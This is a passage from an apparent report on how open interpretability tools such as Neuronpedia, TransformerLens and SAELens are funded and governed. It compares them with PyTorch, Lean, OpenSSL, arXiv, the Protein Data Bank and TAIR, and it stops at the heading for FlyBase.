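Hosting is a significant expense. Gemma 3 27B and the copy that writes its descriptions need two 80 GB GPUs, and the equivalent pair for Llama 3.3 70B needs 280 GB of memory, or four of the same GPUs. Running all six for a year at $2 per GPU-hour costs $105,120, excluding the second half of each autoencoder. Lin's highest estimate for Neuronpedia's entire server bill in 2024 was $60,000. Neuronpedia may reduce the cost by storing parameters in fewer bytes or by sharing one copy of Llama among several tools, and Anthropic may contribute.

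The method also had a serious fault at release, as the autoencoders sometimes produce fabricated explanations. Lin and Chanin asked readers to design tests for this that would be hard to cheat, and invited them to train autoencoders for other models and improve the training method. A contributor, Andy Xu, soon trained one for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not use it to reproduce more complex results, such as signs that a model plans ahead when writing poetry.

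The Jacobian lens is a much lighter tool. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how small changes in one layer's activations alter a later result. Researchers can average many of these tables into a single map for each layer and use it to read out the concepts a model is about to draw on. For example, a Qwen model immediately gave the right answer when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed "spiders" as the leading concept in the layers before the answer.

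Neuronpedia added the lens for ten more models within days of the launch, and in its July post it offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It also asked outsiders to contribute lenses for larger models and other families. A lens for Claude would be of little use without access to Claude's activations, so this public version also covers only open-weight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey later made the J++ lens by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each and discarding the clusters that produced poor readouts. They present the work as preliminary, so a host that adopts it now gets a better tool early but may have to replace it again.

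### How far Neuronpedia depends on the labs

Neuronpedia's front page allows a rough measure of dependence. In October 2026 it listed 35 releases, nine of them marked as featured. Sorted by the names next to each, they came from the following sources:

| Source | Featured | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its fellows | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire | 0 | 4 | 4 |
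| Universities, non-profits and individuals | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Anonymous, under peer review | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two labs account for seven of the nine featured releases (78%) but only eight of the 35 releases overall (23%). The other two featured releases are a circuit-tracing project from Fudan University in Shanghai and SAE Bench, a set of tests by Karvonen and Can Rager. Some of the individuals in the fourth row may have worked for companies that aren't named on the page.

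The 78% depends on what Neuronpedia chooses to feature, and would probably change if the editors changed. To attract visitors, its editors have reason to promote the newest and best-known work. The 23% counts a single SAE from one researcher the same as Gemma Scope, which has hundreds. Google DeepMind's share would be far higher if it were weighted by the number of features.

The list of supporters is even less useful for judging dependence. It includes Anthropic but gives no amount, so the company's money could be 2% of the budget or 50%.

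Neuronpedia depends even more on companies for the models it covers. Of the 40 models on its front page, 18 come from Google and 12 from Alibaba. Three come from non-profits, two from the Allen Institute for AI and one from EleutherAI. None comes from Anthropic, the largest source of featured releases. If Anthropic stopped helping, researchers could keep using every tool it has published, though new methods would arrive more slowly. If Google and Alibaba stopped releasing open-weight models, Neuronpedia would gradually become a site about old models, regardless of who funded it.

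### Computing credits

Some companies give researchers credit on their own services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training and adapting models, to support safety research on open-weight models. The company suggests topics such as safeguards that survive later retraining, signs that a model is learning to cheat its training, and ways to estimate the worst a released model could do. It also welcomes other proposals. One of its questions, why narrow training sometimes makes a model misbehave broadly, would suit interpretability researchers well.

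Credits cannot pay a maintainer because only the company that issues them accepts them. They help a tool's budget only by replacing computing the project would have bought with cash. Suppose a library spends $150,000 a year on a developer and $10,000 on computing. A grant of $50,000 in credits frees at most $10,000, or about three and a half weeks of the developer's pay. The other $40,000 can only fund extra experiments.

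Computing credits cost the company less than their face value. If a dollar's worth of computing costs it 40 cents to provide, a $50,000 grant costs it $20,000, and even less if the machines would have stood idle. The recipients also learn to use the company's service and may pay for it after the credits run out. A project that writes its code around one company's service has to rewrite that code before it can move to another.

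Credits work well for a job that is nearly all computing, such as Decode Research's dashboards for Gemma Scope. If credits bought ordinary GPU time at $2 an hour, $50,000 would pay for 25,000 hours, enough to train many single SAEs but less than a third of Gemma Scope. The finished tools would need hosting and support, so a credit grant can easily increase the cash a project has to raise. A funder could pair credits with cash, for example $25,000 for staff with every $50,000 in credits.

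### Goodfire

A company could also sell interpretability and share some of what it makes. Goodfire, a start-up in this business, has raised far more than any of the non-profits that maintain open tools. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors in its $50 million round in 2025, which Menlo Ventures led. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That announcement does not name Anthropic, although its list of investors ends with "and others".

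In December 2024 Goodfire launched its first public product, Ember, which resembled a commercial Neuronpedia. Researchers and businesses could use this remote service to find features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and turn them up or down. Goodfire called it the first hosted service of its kind, though Neuronpedia says its own launched in March of that year. Ember's early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and Apollo Research, a safety organisation.

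Goodfire has made a fair amount of its work public. It promised to publish the SAEs behind Ember and did so in January 2025. Later it released an SAE for an image generator and a public painting application that shows what the features do. It has also published an account of how its engineers collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, which few academic groups can run. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues released a public atlas of neurons with their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The lead author, Curt Tigges, was formerly at Decode Research, and the public still benefits from Tigges's research.

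Goodfire keeps other parts of its business private, including its work for customers. It removed features linked to harmful or explicit content from Ember and considered requests from safety researchers who wanted to study them. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that a company decided which outsiders could examine some of the features most relevant to safety.

Goodfire then withdrew the public service. The conference organiser AI Engineer reports, in its account of a Goodfire talk, that the company deprecated its SAE demonstration and programming interface in February 2026, 14 months after the launch. The new investment arrived in the same month, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, the company is bringing its work together in Silico, a new platform for language models and the life sciences. A start-up has to serve the customers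 who pay, and Goodfire presumably earned less from academics who wanted to adjust features in a two-year-old Llama model than from other customers.

In October 2026, after Goodfire's Ember service had ended, Neuronpedia still hosted the company's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, because Goodfire had published the files and a non-profit was willing to host them. Researchers who had written experiments for Ember had to move them to another system, but they could still use the SAE. Anyone who builds on a commercial service should therefore ask for the files early, while the company still has a reason to want their goodwill.

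A commercial interpretability company may not stay independent of the leading labs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff investigated how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A purchase would have given Anthropic's main rival control of a supplier that Anthropic had backed, and Goodfire's other customers would have had to decide whether to keep sharing their data.

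### Whose agenda

The best argument for relying on the labs is that they supply the newest methods for free. A university that wanted natural language autoencoders in 2026 didn't have to invent them or train one for a 70-billion-parameter model. Open code also lets outsiders extend methods beyond what the labs did. The Fudan team, for example, extended circuit tracing to attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. The labs also use ideas from outsiders. Lin and Chanin trace natural language autoencoders partly to earlier work by Karvonen and others.

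Critics can reply that outsiders end up maintaining an agenda set inside the labs, and Gemma Scope 2 is their best example. Its SAEs came out 18 days after *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Decode Research was still preparing pages for them in late January. McDougall and colleagues list the problems they hope outsiders will solve with the new tools, but are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". Meanwhile, Chanin was adding several new SAE designs to SAELens.

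The same could happen again soon. In November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone worked on the study as an Anthropic fellow. Less than two weeks earlier, Goodfire's researchers had also argued for studying neurons directly. If both groups are right, Neuronpedia will have to build tools for neurons while continuing to support the SAEs that most existing research uses.

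This criticism goes too far if it means that the labs control what outsiders study. Most of the releases on Neuronpedia came from neither lab. They include AxBench, a Stanford project which reported that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders" (SAEs) at steering models. That result was awkward for Neuronpedia, which had put so much work into SAEs. McDougall and colleagues themselves invite outsiders to look for flaws in SAEs and compare them with simpler methods.

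The criticism is much stronger for staff time. Decode Research has very few people, so preparing a lab's release takes time away from work that users have asked for. Labs could fix this fairly cheaply. Whenever a lab asks an outside group to host a tool as demanding as a natural language autoencoder, it could include about $255,000, which would cover six GPUs and a developer for a year. If the lab also let the group decide how to use the developer's time, the money would pay for some of the work users want as well as the lab's own release.

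## Open-source foundations and other legal homes

A project's legal home is the person or organisation that receives money, employs developers and signs contracts on its behalf. TransformerLens, for example, is a collection of files, so it can't do these things itself. If a lab wanted to give $255,000 along with its next tool, the tool's legal home would need an account to receive the money.

### What a legal home controls

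Some grantmakers, especially private foundations, give only to registered charities, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. So a legal home first provides a bank account that donors can use. The organisation that receives a grant normally also hires the staff, signs the contracts for servers and is responsible for any debts. It may register the project's name as a trademark to stop others from using it for a different product.

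Other, less formal powers belong to the people who own the domain name, hold the server passwords, and decide which changes go into the code. Research papers link to pages on neuronpedia.org, and those links would break if the domain's owner let the registration lapse, even if every file survived.

One organisation can hold a project's money while another group controls its code. The R Foundation in Vienna holds the copyright in R, a programming language for statistics, but a group of volunteers called the R Core Team has the right to change the code. The volunteers kept that right when the foundation received $450,000 from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund (R Consortium, *The Sovereign Tech Fund invests $450,000 in R Foundation*).

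In small projects, these powers often end up with different people by accident. Bloom hosted SAELens in his own repository while Decode Research raised money for it. He then left for a government job, which could have delayed every release if he had been the only administrator and had lost access to his account. Projects can reduce this risk at no cost by appointing a second administrator.

### Five kinds of home

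An individual's repository is the simplest home, and a university is the usual one for a tool that begins as research. A project can also operate under the legal status of an existing charity, which acts as its fiscal sponsor. A larger project can become an independent non-profit, like the Apache Software Foundation, which provides servers, security and legal help to many software projects. It can also join a foundation with paying corporate members, such as the PyTorch Foundation.

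| Legal home | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual's repository | SAELens under Bloom | Almost nothing | One person can lose interest or access |
| Fiscal sponsor | Decode Research at Ashgro | Usually 5–10% of income | The sponsor has the final say over money |
| University | NDIF at Northeastern | Overheads, often half or more of direct costs on US federal grants | Academic careers reward papers more than repairs |
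| Independent non-profit | Apache | Its own administrators, accountants and board | Expensive for a small project |
| Member-funded foundation | PyTorch | Companies pay up to $350,000 a year each | Needs companies that are willing to pay |

The university's percentage isn't directly comparable with the sponsor's. University overheads also pay for offices, libraries and laboratories, though a two-person software project may have little use for a laboratory.

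Ashgro specialises in AI safety projects. Under its usual arrangement, known as Model A or comprehensive fiscal sponsorship, a project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro handles the accounting and the legal and tax paperwork, while the project's staff do the research. Its fee depends on the project's size, number of employees and complexity. A fee of 5–10% would be $12,500 to $25,000 on the $250,000 that Lin sought in 2024.

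*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes another sponsor, which charges about 7% of what a project spends and requires it to spend at least $100,000 a year. TransformerLens would have been too small at the $5,000 a month ($60,000 a year) that Meyer requested in 2025.

In return for these services, the project gives up some control. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* explains that under Model A, the sponsor has ultimate control over the project's assets and liabilities. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that some sponsors closely oversee a project's activities and restrict how it uses its funds, while others leave it largely alone. Before signing, a project should ask whether it can take its name, domain and remaining money to another sponsor. Ashgro also gets most of its income from fees on its projects'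 grants, so a fall in AI safety funding would hurt the sponsor and its projects at the same time.

A project that became independent would swap the percentage for a roughly fixed bill. If its income is *R*, the sponsor's fee is a share *r* of that income, and its own administration would cost *F*, independence is cheaper when

*R* > *F* / *r*

If a part-time administrator, an accountant and insurance cost $50,000 a year, a project saves money by becoming independent only when its annual income is above $500,000 with a sponsor that charges 10%, or above $1 million with one that charges 5%. Few interpretability tools come close to that income. NDIF averages $2.25 million a year, but a university already hosts it.

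The Apache Software Foundation is an example of independence on a larger scale. It has an annual budget of nearly $3 million, spends less than 10% of it on overheads and receives no government money, according to its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026). Companies sponsor the foundation but get no vote in return, and individuals elected by their peers govern it. Most of the money pays for shared services, so a developer who needs a salary to work on one Apache project generally has to find an employer.

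### Copying code and copying a service

A project's legal home matters less if others can continue the work without it. Decode releases Neuronpedia's code and data under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, republish or sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The owner can put later versions under stricter terms but can't take back the versions already released. If Decode closed, another group could fork the project, meaning continue it from the last public copy.

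The database Redis shows how quickly this can happen. In March 2024 the company that owns Redis put new versions under stricter licences. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. These companies had the right to copy Redis and the engineers to work on the copy. A fork of TransformerLens would be just as legal, but it would need someone to do Larson's job.

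Permissive licences don't oblige anyone to give improvements back. A diagram on Decode's fundraising page shows researchers, start-ups and labs copying Neuronpedia, and researchers then contributing to the shared version. But a company could improve the code and keep the result private. Copyleft licences such as the GPL prevent some of this by requiring anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code, though many companies avoid copyleft code for that reason.

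A hosted service is much harder to copy than a software library. Downloading Neuronpedia's data and archiving it for a year would cost less than $2,000, but a new host would also need GPUs for the live experiments, which would cost more than $100,000 a year for the natural language autoencoders alone. Neuronpedia leaves email addresses out of its data exports to protect users' privacy, so users would have to register again. The old name and web address would still belong to someone else, and the engineers who understood the whole system might have found other jobs.

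An archive would be enough to check a published result, but a researcher in the middle of an experiment needs the live service. A licence gives that researcher little protection unless the operator has also arranged for someone to take over the domain and servers.

### OpenSSL

A well-known failure of software maintenance involved OpenSSL, the open-source code that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 companies around the world relied on it, but only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on it full time. Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, wrote that April that donations had typically come to about $2,000 a year. Commercial contracts brought in more, but always less than $1 million a year, and customers mostly paid for work they needed themselves.

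Security researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the byte plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A volunteer had contributed the faulty code, Henson had reviewed and accepted it, and it had been in public releases for two years.

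Within weeks, 13 companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, responded by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative through the Linux Foundation. Each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, a member-funded body also part of the Linux Foundation, replaced it in 2020. OpenSSL's team also reorganised, and since 2024 a non-profit foundation and a corporation that sells support have run the project together.

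Each company's $100,000 was less than the cost of one engineer, and any of them could have paid it in 2013. They were free-riding, like the 40 research groups in the code library example, and stopped only when their own businesses were threatened. An error in an interpretability library is unlikely to threaten companies in the same way. It could invalidate dozens of papers, but it would not expose bank customers' passwords, so donors would be unwise to wait for a failure to prompt companies to provide funding.

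### Scientific Python

NumPy and Astropy resemble interpretability tools more closely, since researchers wrote them for other researchers. NumPy handles large tables of numbers in the programming language Python, and much of science and machine learning depends on it. Version 1.0 came out in 2006, but NumPy received no dedicated funding until 2017, when the Moore and Sloan foundations gave the University of California, Berkeley, a total of about $1.3 million for about two years of paid development.

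Astropy provides shared software for astronomers. In *The Astropy Problem* (2016), Demitri Muna and many other astronomers complained that volunteers had written and run it for five years with effectively no funding, although most of the field used it. The Moore Foundation later gave it about $900,000 over three years, and NASA has also supported it. Astropy belongs to NumFOCUS, a charity that acts as fiscal sponsor for scientific software, so it had a legal home that could take donations long before it received much money.

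The largest private programme for such tools came from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Unusually, it paid for maintenance as well as growth. According to the initiative's *CZI Awards $16 Million for Foundational Open Source Software Tools*, the fourth round gave $11.1 million to 35 projects important to biomedicine, an average of about $317,000 each. By the sixth round, the Kavli Foundation and Wellcome had joined and total spending had reached $53 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Why Three Top Science Philanthropies Think Open Source Software’s a Good Investment*.

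The data-cleaning program OpenRefine cut its operating budget to about $50,000 after its fifth-round grant ended, with $30,000 for a managing director and $20,000 for community support. A $25,000 donation will help it through 2026. The advisory committee chose to protect the director's post, which makes sense because someone has to look for the next grant. But OpenRefine now has no paid developer. TransformerLens had one in 2025, though it had hardly any organisation.

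A successor to the Chan Zuckerberg programme has already begun. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) announced $20 million from Wellcome and Biohub, which Chan and Zuckerberg also fund. In the first call, specialised tools can receive up to $250,000 over two years and foundational libraries up to $1 million over the same period, according to Research Software Kent's *Open Source for Science Fund* (2026). At $150,000 a year per developer, the smaller grant would pay one developer for 20 months and the larger would pay three for the full two years. Applicants can be anywhere in the world and don't have to be non-profits. But the first call covers only the life sciences, so TransformerLens would have to wait for a later one.

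US federal money is also available. *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems* (2026) offers $40 million for about 60 awards, or about $667,000 each on average, to turn research software into projects that a wider community can sustain. Applications close on 2 March 2027. NNsight, which began as university research and now has users at many institutions, looks like a good candidate.

It is harder to tell how NumFOCUS itself has fared since the Chan Zuckerberg money began to run down, because the newest report in its list of *Annual Reports* in July 2026 covered 2024. A project choosing a sponsor should ask for newer accounts, since the sponsor will hold its money.

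### The PyTorch Foundation

PyTorch started at Meta, which handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) named AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia to the first board. Several of these companies compete with each other, which gave them a reason to prefer a neutral owner to a rival. PyTorch's largest users can also easily afford to pay for it.

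Companies can join the PyTorch Foundation at three levels:

| Level | Annual fee | Votes on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One seat each |
| Gold | $150,000 | One seat for every three members |
| Silver | Sliding scale | One seat for every ten members, up to three seats |

Universities and non-profits can join as associates for free, and anyone can contribute code without joining. The Linux Foundation's membership agreement requires paying members to belong to the Linux Foundation as well, which adds to the cost.

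With eight Platinum, six Gold and 20 Silver members, the Platinum members would pay $2.8 million in total and hold eight seats. The Gold members would pay $900,000 in total and share two seats, or $450,000 per seat, compared with $350,000 for Platinum. The Silver members would also share two seats. The charter adds a representative of the technical advisory council and allows for one from the associates, so the Platinum members would have eight of 13 or 14 votes.

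According to the PyTorch Foundation, its board controls the foundation's business, but PyTorch's maintainers define how they make technical decisions. A company can't buy the right to approve a change to the code. Paid membership does give companies some influence over larger decisions. Platinum members appoint voters to the technical advisory council, which decides whether to admit new projects, and the foundation advertises membership as a way to influence "technical priorities, approaches, and code". The foundation has spent its money on conferences, training and similar activities, while Meta and other companies pay many of PyTorch's developers.

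The PyTorch Foundation's charter lets members leave on ten business days' notice, though they still owe any unpaid fees. Losing one of eight Platinum members would be manageable, but a foundation with only three would lose a third of its fees if one left. Member companies also control the budget in much smaller foundations. At the GraphQL Foundation (2026), which looks after a language for requesting data from web services, they approve it through the governing board.

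### Lean's temporary organisation

The developers of Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, chose a legal home that was meant to be temporary. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013. Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,967,868 to help set up a focused research organisation (FRO), a non-profit that works on one problem for a few years and then disbands. Sloan chose this form because it had found that academic structures and incentives were poorly suited to such engineering work. Lean's parent charity, Convergent Research, has launched ten of these organisations, according to a Federation of American Scientists interview with its head, Adam Marblestone.

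Lean's organisation started in July 2023 with a five-year mission, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*. In October 2025 Breitner, one of its developers, listed a team of about 20 people. If each cost $150,000 a year, the team would cost $3 million a year, and Sloan's grant alone would have covered less than eight months. The organisation also had money from the Simons Foundation and Richard Merkin's foundation, among others.

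Larger gifts followed in July 2025, when Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, split equally between the Lean organisation and Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*). The organisation's half again went to new work. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), it pays five engineers for three years to build better interfaces and writing tools.

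Companies that use Lean donated later. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI system uses Lean to check its answers, gave $300,000 in February 2026 (*Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*). In July Amazon made the largest donation in Lean FRO's history. Amazon hasn't published the amount, but it should be more than Gerko's $5 million. By October Lean's website was reporting additional support from XTX Markets.

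Amazon uses Lean to prove that parts of its cloud software behave correctly. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon executives argue that customers, auditors and regulators will trust a proof more if they can inspect the tools behind it, which is easier when a community governs those tools in the open. Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs. But Lean isn't entirely separate from Amazon, because de Moura leads Lean's technical work and holds a senior post at Amazon.

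Lean does not yet have a permanent home. Sloan's grant description included plans for a separate Lean Foundation, and in its second-year plan Lean FRO still aimed for a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust. The latest plan, from Lean FRO (2026), runs to February 2027 and covers software, proofs and AI projects but no new foundation. Lean FRO's five years end in July 2028. Lean's donors have solved the problem of what came after the first grant, and they could extend the present organisation, but they have yet to show that a temporary organisation can become a lasting one.

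A similar organisation could suit a large interpretability project with a clear goal, such as building a single engine that works with every new model design. It would suit TransformerLens less well, because the software will still need maintenance after five years.

### Whether interpretability tools could support a foundation

A modest foundation for interpretability tools might spend $980,000 a year: $600,000 on four developers, $280,000 on 16 GPUs to run one large model, and $100,000 on administration. Three members paying PyTorch's Platinum fee, or seven paying its Gold fee, would cover this by bringing in $1.05 million.

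Finding those members would be difficult. The obvious candidates are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, followed by Goodfire and perhaps Meta and Alibaba. Even if all six joined at the Gold level, their combined $900,000 would be too little. The frontier labs also have their own internal tools and can use the public ones for free. Amazon runs software every day that depends on Lean, but no large company is known to depend on TransformerLens like this.

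The three frontier labs could easily fund the whole foundation at the Platinum level. Under PyTorch's rules, they would then hold most of the board's votes, so a foundation meant to keep the tools independent of the labs would answer mainly to them. Their rivalry would give some protection against joint control, as it does at PyTorch, but all three might be reluctant to fund a tool that outsiders could use to embarrass them. Apache's model, in which sponsors don't get votes, would be safer, though it gives companies less reason to pay.

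Academic users could not replace them either. If 100 research groups each paid $1,000 a year, the total would be $100,000, less than one developer's salary. Collecting the fees would use up some of the money, and the poorest groups would drop out. Interpretability tools have many users, but too few paying ones to support a foundation of their own. This could change if regulators or insurers began to require companies to inspect their models' internals, because those companies would then need the tools to do business.

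Joining an existing organisation is cheaper. If TransformerLens and SAELens together raised $300,000 a year for two developers, a sponsor charging 5–10% would take $15,000 to $30,000, compared with the assumed $50,000 cost of running a separate charity. SAELens could already seek sponsorship through Decode's relationship with Ashgro. Another option is NumFOCUS, which has experience with scientific software and a programme of small development grants.

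The PyTorch Foundation would also be a logical home, since it hosts PyTorch, on which NNsight is built, and now vLLM, which Neuronpedia's interp-engine runs on. It could hold a tool's trademark and reassure users that no single lab owned the tool. But its technical council would have to accept the project, and it might consider a library with one maintainer too fragile. Neither a sponsor nor a foundation would normally pay Larson to repair TransformerLens, so donors would still have to fund his salary.

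## What happened to comparable scientific databases and services

Scientists in other fields have relied for decades on free online services that need funding every year. Five well-known examples are arXiv, which distributes research papers; the Protein Data Bank; the plant database TAIR; the fruit-fly database FlyBase; and the CVE catalogue of software flaws. All five serve much larger communities than any interpretability tool does, yet four have lost a main source of support or come within hours of losing it.

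### arXiv

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 on a computer under a desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and moved it to Cornell University in 2001. Researchers post papers on arXiv, often before peer review, and anyone can read them for free. Physics Today (2026) reports that monthly submissions grew from about 3,000 in 2001 to more than 30,000 in March 2026. The service now needs nearly 30 staff.

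Its income for the fiscal year that ended in June 2023 shows how Cornell, foundations and member libraries shared the cost:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell, in kind | $891,173 | 33% |
| Member universities, libraries and laboratories | $741,846 | 28% |
| Grants for particular projects | $530,894 | 20% |
| Foundation gifts | $325,000 | 12% |
| Affiliates, such as professional societies | $108,000 | 4% |
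| Individual donors | $73,679 | 3% |
| Company sponsors | $20,000 | 1% |

Cornell's share consisted of overheads such as accounting, personnel management and office space. arXiv had 278 members, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, so each paid about $2,670 on average, with the amount depending on how many papers its researchers submit. Companies gave only $20,000, although the same report describes explosive growth in submissions about AI. arXiv's *Funding Support* page suggests that a company give between $10,000 and $200,000 a year, so two companies giving the minimum would account for the whole $20,000.

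arXiv spent $668,000 more than it received that year and covered the gap from its reserves. Larger grants followed, mostly for specific improvements. The Simons Foundation gave $5 million over three years to move the service to the cloud and modernise its code. NSF gave another $5 million over five years, but much of that went to Cornell computer scientists developing search tools. In November 2025, Price (2025) reported another $7 million from Schmidt Sciences and NASA to finish the modernisation and study personalised recommendations.

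In fiscal 2025 arXiv spent about $6.7 million and had a deficit of $297,000, which Cornell's technology campus covered. Cornell was also facing federal funding cuts, and Greg Morrisett, the dean responsible for arXiv, told Physics Today that it would not have the money to keep covering deficits. Some foreign donors were also reluctant to give money to an American university and trust that arXiv would benefit. Morrisett added that universities aren't used to paying what good software engineers cost.

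On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent non-profit. bioRxiv and medRxiv, which serve biology and medicine, had made a similar move the year before, according to Science (2026). Cornell and the Simons Foundation appointed arXiv's first board of eight and will remain the non-profit's legal members for up to five years. The board oversees the chief executive, Penelope Lewis, who started in August. Advisory councils of scientists, moderators and librarians continue as before.

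Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million for the new organisation over three to five years from Simons Foundation International, Siegel Family Endowment and XTX Markets, the trading firm whose founder also backed Lean. The money can pay for general operations as well as new development. Spread over five years, it comes to $3.44 million a year, or 51% of what arXiv spent in fiscal 2025. Over three years, it would be $5.73 million a year, or 86%.

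arXiv now depends less on one university and more on a few foundations. Although it had more than five million monthly users in 2023, their institutions' membership contributions that year would cover only 11% of its 2025 costs. Voluntary membership fees are unlikely to cover a larger share of the costs of an interpretability tool with a few thousand users.

### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971, stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It now holds more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures, which anyone can download for free. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, on this data, a use that the archive's funders in the 1970s could not have planned for.

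Several agencies have long shared the American costs. NSF (1996) announced a joint four-year award from four government organisations to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which then ran the archive. A group led by Rutgers University took over a few years later, and the archive survived the change. Today Rutgers and the University of California, San Diego run the American centre, RCSB PDB, with money from NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*.

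The latest funding renewal for the Protein Data Bank's American centre is worth $49.4 million, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*. That is about $9.9 million a year if it covers the same five years as the NIH award for 2024 to 2028. Partner centres in Europe and Japan, which have their own funders, process new structures and distribute the same archive under common rules set by an international partnership. If the American centre closed, researchers would lose its website and staff, but the other centres could still supply the data.

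The best-known estimate of the archive's value uses replacement cost:

value = number of structures × average cost of determining one again

Replacing the more than 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank would cost over $20 billion, at the $100,000 per structure assumed on RCSB PDB's *Impact* page. A 2017 Rutgers analysis, done when the archive was smaller, put the cost at $12 billion. RCSB PDB, the American centre, spends $9.9 million a year, or about $1 for every $2,000 of the higher estimate.

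That large ratio is easy to overinterpret. Replacement cost measures what researchers spent to produce the data, including data that nobody uses any more. If only one structure in ten were worth determining again, the estimate would fall to $2 billion. The ratio also assumes that all the data would be lost without funding for the centre, but the partners have copies.

Another method is to estimate how much time the service saves. If 100,000 researchers each save five hours a year and their time is worth $50 an hour, the benefit is $25 million a year, about two and a half times the American budget. This is closer to what a funder needs to know, but it depends on users' guesses about how they would have managed without the service. A third method is to ask users how much they would pay to keep the service, but they may exaggerate if they know they won't have to pay.

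None of these totals shows whether the next $1 million is worth spending. To decide that, a funder would have to compare the archive with and without the extra money, for example by estimating how much longer new structures would wait for checking without it. Similarly, repeating Gemma Scope's training might cost $175,000 in computing, but that figure does not show what the files are worth to anyone or whether hosting them for another year is worth the expense.

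### TAIR

TAIR is a database about *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant biologists study much as other biologists study mice. Its curators read new papers and record what each gene does. NSF paid for it from 1999 to 2013, according to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Funding*.

Users of The Arabidopsis Information Resource had several years' warning that its grant would end, and held workshops that led to published proposals in 2010 and 2012. In 2013 the remaining staff founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to run the database on money from its users, and subscriptions began in 2014. *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024), Phoenix's own history of the database, presents the move to user funding as the alternative to closing.

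Universities, individual researchers and companies subscribe to TAIR, and China pays for access through its national science library. According to The Node, a website for biologists, an institution's price depends on how much its people used TAIR in the previous year. As a hypothetical example, if TAIR needed $1 million from universities and one university accounted for 2% of their total use, that university would pay $20,000.

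Subscriptions have paid for TAIR's operations for more than ten years, while NSF and the Sloan Foundation have supported other parts of Phoenix's work. Buyers have also committed for longer than many donors do. UC Davis' *Purchase Agreement* (2014) covers three years, from April 2014 to March 2017, whereas many interpretability grants last six months.

TAIR became somewhat less accessible when it moved to subscriptions. People without a subscription can view only a limited number of pages, and they wait a year for newly curated data to become freely available. Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, who worked on TAIR and at Phoenix, described the change as a test of whether users could fund a scientific database. Users did fund it, but the restrictions shut out readers who would have cost almost nothing to serve.

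Neuronpedia could try something similar. Fifty universities paying $5,000 a year each would raise the $250,000 that Lin sought in 2024. But TAIR can charge for early access because its newest data are worth having a year early and remain useful for decades. A year's delay on a set of SAEs could cover most of the time that researchers want them. Neuronpedia also publishes its code and data under a licence that lets anyone copy them, so a paywall around its stored pages would be easy to avoid. A subscription to the live experiments, which need GPUs, is more realistic.

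### FlyBase

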